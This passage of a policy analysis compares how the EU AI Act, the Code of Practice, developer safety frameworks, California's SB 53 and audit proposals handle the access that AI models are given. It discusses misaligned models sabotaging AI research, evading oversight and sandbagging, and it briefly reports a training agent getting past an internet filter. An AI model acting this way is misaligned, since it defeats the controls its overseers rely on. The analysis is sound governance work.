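An argument from restriction also includes a narrower inability argument, that the system cannot get past the barrier. Evaluators need to test that claim too, against the particular barrier, and retest it when a stronger model takes over the role.

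## How current laws and safety frameworks treat access

Most laws and safety frameworks use capability to decide which models need attention. They differ more in how they then treat access, including whether giving a model new access, such as a credential, is enough to require the developer to repeat its assessment.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is classed this way if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

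A change in access cannot affect that presumption. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, counts computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but connecting the model to a bank account involves no such computation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and adds tools with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, a typical value in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. The presumption does not cover this model, even though it performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.

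When the Commission designates a model by its own decision, the criteria listed in the recital include the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to", alongside the size of its training data and its number of users. Tools therefore count as evidence that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model above the threshold. The Act does not separate what the model can do from what people have connected it to. Khoo and colleagues similarly treat an internet search as a capability.

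In principle, the Commission could designate a smaller model because of its tools. But a new tool does not automatically start the designation process, and the provider has no duty to reassess an undesignated model. A model above the threshold keeps its presumed status even if it only answers questions in a text window.

The Act also has a chapter on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, so the chapter's rules could differ for two uses of the same model. However, these rules do not determine which models carry systemic risk.

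### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, separates capability from access much more clearly than the Act does. Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, classifies skill at using tools and the ability to operate autonomously as capabilities. It classifies access to tools, computing power or physical systems as an affordance, and includes the level of human oversight among the affordances and other sources.

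Providers have to consider all of these when they identify and analyse risks. Capability becomes more important when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they generally have to sort risks into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", to which they may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The measure does not name affordances, so a provider could comply with tiers that don't mention access, although it must take its whole risk analysis into account when it applies those tiers.

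Appendix 3.2 partly settles the dispute about what a capability test should include by requiring testers to match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Expected use includes integrations that the provider plans or is considering. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the provider can rule out a similar use of its own. For example, if customers already connect comparable models to payment systems, a provider can't test its new model only in a chat window.

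The testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. No equivalent rule covers access the model might obtain for itself. The appendix instructs testers to guard against sandbagging, but a model can perform at full ability in a test and still lack a credential it would later find in somebody's email. For a misaligned system, the expected tool access is only the minimum that tests should include.

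The Code requires a provider to do a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must repeat it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Examples of such grounds include more computation while the model runs, new integrations, serious incidents or near misses, and a material change in affordances, such as "access to additional tools". Giving a model new access can therefore require a new assessment even if its weights are unchanged.

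The word "materially" leaves room for access to grow through small grants, like the ten in the earlier example that together cut a 20-hour path to 7 hours. The Code partly closes this gap. A provider has to update its report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, and it can't skip an update by claiming that nothing has changed if the model's affordances have. Measure 1.2 also lets a provider use changes in affordances as a trigger for lighter tests, alongside training compute and elapsed time.

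If the provider sells a model with a new payment tool, it must finish the assessment before the tool goes on the market. If it gives the same tool to an agent that only its own staff use, it must update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for doing so. Measure 4.2 still applies to internal use, and allows it only if the risks are acceptable. But the provider can give the agent the tool first and submit the updated report later, even though the agent might be able to reach the code that trains its successor.

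Access that customers grant is harder to cover. The chapter applies to model providers and places no duties on a company that gives its accounts agent a bank password. The provider is supposed to monitor its model after release and assess foreseeable integrations, but it may never learn that a particular company has done this. Measure 7.6 can work only if someone tells the provider about the change or the provider's monitoring detects it.

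**Models that count as similarly safe.** A provider can avoid some of this work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it has already assessed. It then needs no independent external evaluation and no six-monthly update. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different risk scenario.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
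3. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

The third condition omits affordances, although the Code includes them in most similar lists. If a provider gives payment credentials to a model it has already assessed as a chatbot, the weights, benchmark scores and mitigations can all stay the same, so the differences listed in the condition would not reveal the new risk.

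The omission is probably less serious than it looks. A model that can move money creates a new scenario, which a careful provider would notice under the first condition. The end of the third condition covers any other reasonable grounds for concern. But a provider that describes its scenarios in general terms, such as "the model escapes human control", could decide that the credentials change nothing. Adding the word "affordances" would rule out that reading.

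The training threshold is also likely to bring many more providers under these rules than the drafters intended. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They want the Commission to consider thresholds based on factors other than computation, including capability. A capability threshold would identify the most advanced models more accurately, but it would still miss a weaker model with dangerous access.

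### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish their own frameworks. Toh and Jain describe all three as sets of capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. That fits much of what the companies have written, but one important exception is the table of "capability or usage" thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been in effect since 8 July 2026.

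| Anthropic's threshold | Does it depend on access or use? |
|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | No |
| Ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | No |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Yes: people rely on them heavily, and they have "extensive access to sensitive assets" |
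| Automated research and development | Partly: one of two tests is whether AI progress has sped up dramatically |

The misalignment threshold requires heavy reliance on AI systems, extensive access for them, and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model can therefore cross the threshold without any change to its weights if its developer gives it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used extensively inside AI companies.

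The threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This test measures capability, so models could meet it before the company had handed over any of the work. The second is that the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold. This test depends on use, because a model that nobody uses for research cannot produce such an acceleration.

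Anthropic's older policy relied more on capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Under the version that applied until February 2026, the company had to make a case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Even so, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage.

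The newer threshold avoids part of that difficulty. Anthropic can look up which of its systems an agent is allowed to change, whereas it has to estimate whether a model could replace a research team. It still has to judge what counts as "extensive" access and "moderate" subterfuge, since neither is defined numerically.

Once a system crosses the misalignment threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that this kind of sabotage will not happen. At first, the argument may rely mostly on the system's limited capability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence about the system's propensities. This resembles a safety case that moves from arguing that a system is incapable of harm to arguing that its access is restricted, and it makes access more important as models improve.

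However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It does plan to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular risk reports. The reports are supposed to explain how capabilities, threat models and active mitigations fit together, so they are designed to assess them jointly. Since May 2026, the policy has also included a revised approach to updates between regular reports when an individual model's risk changes. Giving a model new access could justify such an update, but the threshold table doesn't automatically require one.

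The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the developers' frameworks with the Code. It uses version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These levels mostly describe what a model can do, but the Critical level for cybersecurity partly concerns a model equipped with tools, so its definition of capability includes some access.

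Access has more effect on when that version of the framework applies. It covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding a major feature, if the change makes the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards unreliable. Giving a model a new tool could therefore trigger a new assessment. Smaller expansions of access would not necessarily do so, and the framework again mostly does not account for access that customers grant.

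The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in any rule that takes effect only at deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

OpenAI addressed safety cases for training runs in a September 2026 statement. These are harder to make than safety cases for finished models because the model's ability changes while the case is supposed to hold. Suppose a barrier adds 16 hours of skilled work to a harmful path. Under Ord's original formula, a system with a 10-hour horizon keeps 33% of the chance of success it would have without the barrier. If training doubles the horizon, the system keeps 57%. An argument based on the model's ability at the start of the run would be out of date by the end, so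 the developer has to test the barrier against the strongest model it expects the run to produce.

Models can also have extensive access during training. Agents that learn by doing tasks need software to work with, and the agent that got past OpenAI's internet filter on 20 September was in training. A safety case for a training run should therefore list the tools and connections in the training environment, along with the additions that would require the developer to stop and reassess.

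Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal deployment. A model of this kind that a few researchers are testing could therefore require a review once the whole company starts to rely on it.

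### One model under different safeguards

OpenAI limits who can use the advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic offers one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. An assessment of capability alone would have to rate both Claude products the same, since they can do the same things without the safeguards. By releasing them on different terms, Anthropic accepts that the risk also depends on the safeguards and on who gets access.

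AI companies can still use capability to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and then use access to decide which customers get which version. Anthropic's policy describes this approach for the first of its weapons thresholds, where the model has filters and the company can exempt trusted users from them.

The method works better for misuse than for misalignment. The developer learns from vetting whether a customer is likely to ask for something harmful, but not whether the model will do something harmful that nobody asked for. The exemption removes a barrier to both kinds of harm.

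An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an ordinary user has a 1% chance of attempting a cyberattack with an agent, the agent has a 0.1% chance of starting one by itself, and filters stop 95% of attacks however they begin. Assume for simplicity that every attack that isn't stopped succeeds. The public version then has about a 0.055% chance of causing an attack. If vetted customers, who have only a 0.01% chance of attempting an attack, get a version without filters, the chance doubles to 0.11%, and the agent accounts for almost all of it.

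Vetted customers may still be the right people to have the restricted version, because they can use it to find and repair flaws. But a developer that counts only misuse would put the risk at 0.05% for the public version and 0.01% for the restricted one, and would wrongly conclude that the public version is riskier. A developer could also easily overlook its own staff, who are the most trusted users and may run agents with the fewest filters and the most access.

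Different safeguards also do little to limit the damage from theft, because the two Claude products use the same model. Stealing the weights behind the more restricted product would give someone the model behind the less restricted one, so Anthropic has to protect both to the standard that the less restricted one requires.

The Code handles such pairs reasonably well. Under its glossary, one model may have versions with different tools or mitigations, and in a general risk assessment "model" includes the versions with few or no mitigations. A comparison under Appendix 2.2 concerns single versions, and mitigations are among the listed differences that matter. If weaker safeguards would materially increase the risk, a provider therefore can't call the less protected version similarly safe just because the benchmark scores match. If the two versions differed only in their tools, the comparison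 would have to rely on the general wording discussed above.

### Internal use under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers how developers use their models internally as well as what they release. It has applied since January 2026 and, according to GovAI, is based partly on the developers' own safety frameworks.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three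 months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

Whether a developer has duties therefore depends on computation and revenue, but what it must assess depends partly on how much freedom it gives its models. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight. A model that evades its developer's control also counts. In each case, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an accounts agent that emptied one company's bank account would fall far short.

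A change in access alone does not clearly require a new assessment. A developer must publish a new report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but it sets its own criteria for "substantially modified" in its framework. One developer could count the addition of a major new tool, while another could count only changes to the weights. The regular summaries are a more reliable check on internal access because they are due even if no one thinks the model has changed. However, an agent could hold a new credential for three months before the next summary is due.

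### Tiers that rise with autonomy

The scheme that Toh and Jain proposed in September 2026 gives autonomy a formal role. It has three tiers: learning, exploration and frontier AI. Weak systems in the first could be open to everyone, while only vetted organisations could use those in the third, with their identities and activity on record. An independent body would place each system by its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the domain, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates:

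tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, use and safety)

A system at level 3 or 4 of the scheme's autonomy scale moves towards the top tier even if its capability alone would put it lower. This could raise the tier of the weaker accounts agent from the earlier comparison. The stronger model, which is limited to a text window, also belongs in the top tier because of its capability. Removing its tools does not lower its tier, since a low score on one axis never cancels a high score on another. The scheme therefore works like capability-based assessment for very capable models and more like joint assessment for weaker ones.

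This caution is sensible if the tools are easy to add later. But the tier then gives a company no reason to restrict a strong model, because the model stays in the top tier whatever the company does. A company can still get some benefit from restrictions within a tier, because systems with better evidence of safety get broader access.

The harder problem is that a model often gains autonomy after it has been assigned a tier. A company could download an open model from the lowest tier, put it in a scaffold, connect it to the company's bank account and turn off approvals. Toh and Jain recognise that people build agents with tools around downloaded models, and that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to the agent, so they would keep frontier weights from the public. Weaker models would remain available, and these can already cause serious accidents when given broad access.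 To apply the autonomy tier to them, the regulator would have to find the company that built the agent, since the company that published the weights did not grant the access.

### Audits of whole organisations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer as a whole. It argues that risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and the company's governance of them interact, so testing a model alone can mislead. The audits would cover internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. The paper's many contributors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want regulation to apply to developers as entities.

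The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is most useful here for its treatment of how long an audit finding stays valid. They note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its surrounding software or its users change. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with reviews after major events and continuous automated checks of things that change quickly, such as software settings.

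Suppose an auditor concludes that a company's research agents can't secretly alter the next model, on the assumption that they have no permission to change the training code. If an engineer later grants that permission, the finding lapses immediately, without anyone having to decide whether the change was material. None of the instruments above makes a finding lapse automatically in this way. Measure 7.2 of the Code comes closest, since it requires a provider to list foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would fail, but the provider chooses the conditions and has to notice when one occurs.

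An automatic lapse works only if the auditor sees the grant. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible. Even an honest company can give auditors an incomplete list of the access it has granted, as PocketOS would have done before it learned what its token could do.

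If auditors recorded every grant of access, their findings would also lapse constantly at a company that changes its agents' tools each week. They would have to state their assumptions broadly enough to survive routine changes, for example that no agent can alter training code without a second person's approval. Such an assumption is easier to monitor than a full list of credentials, and it would still hold if the company gave an agent access to a tool unrelated to training code.
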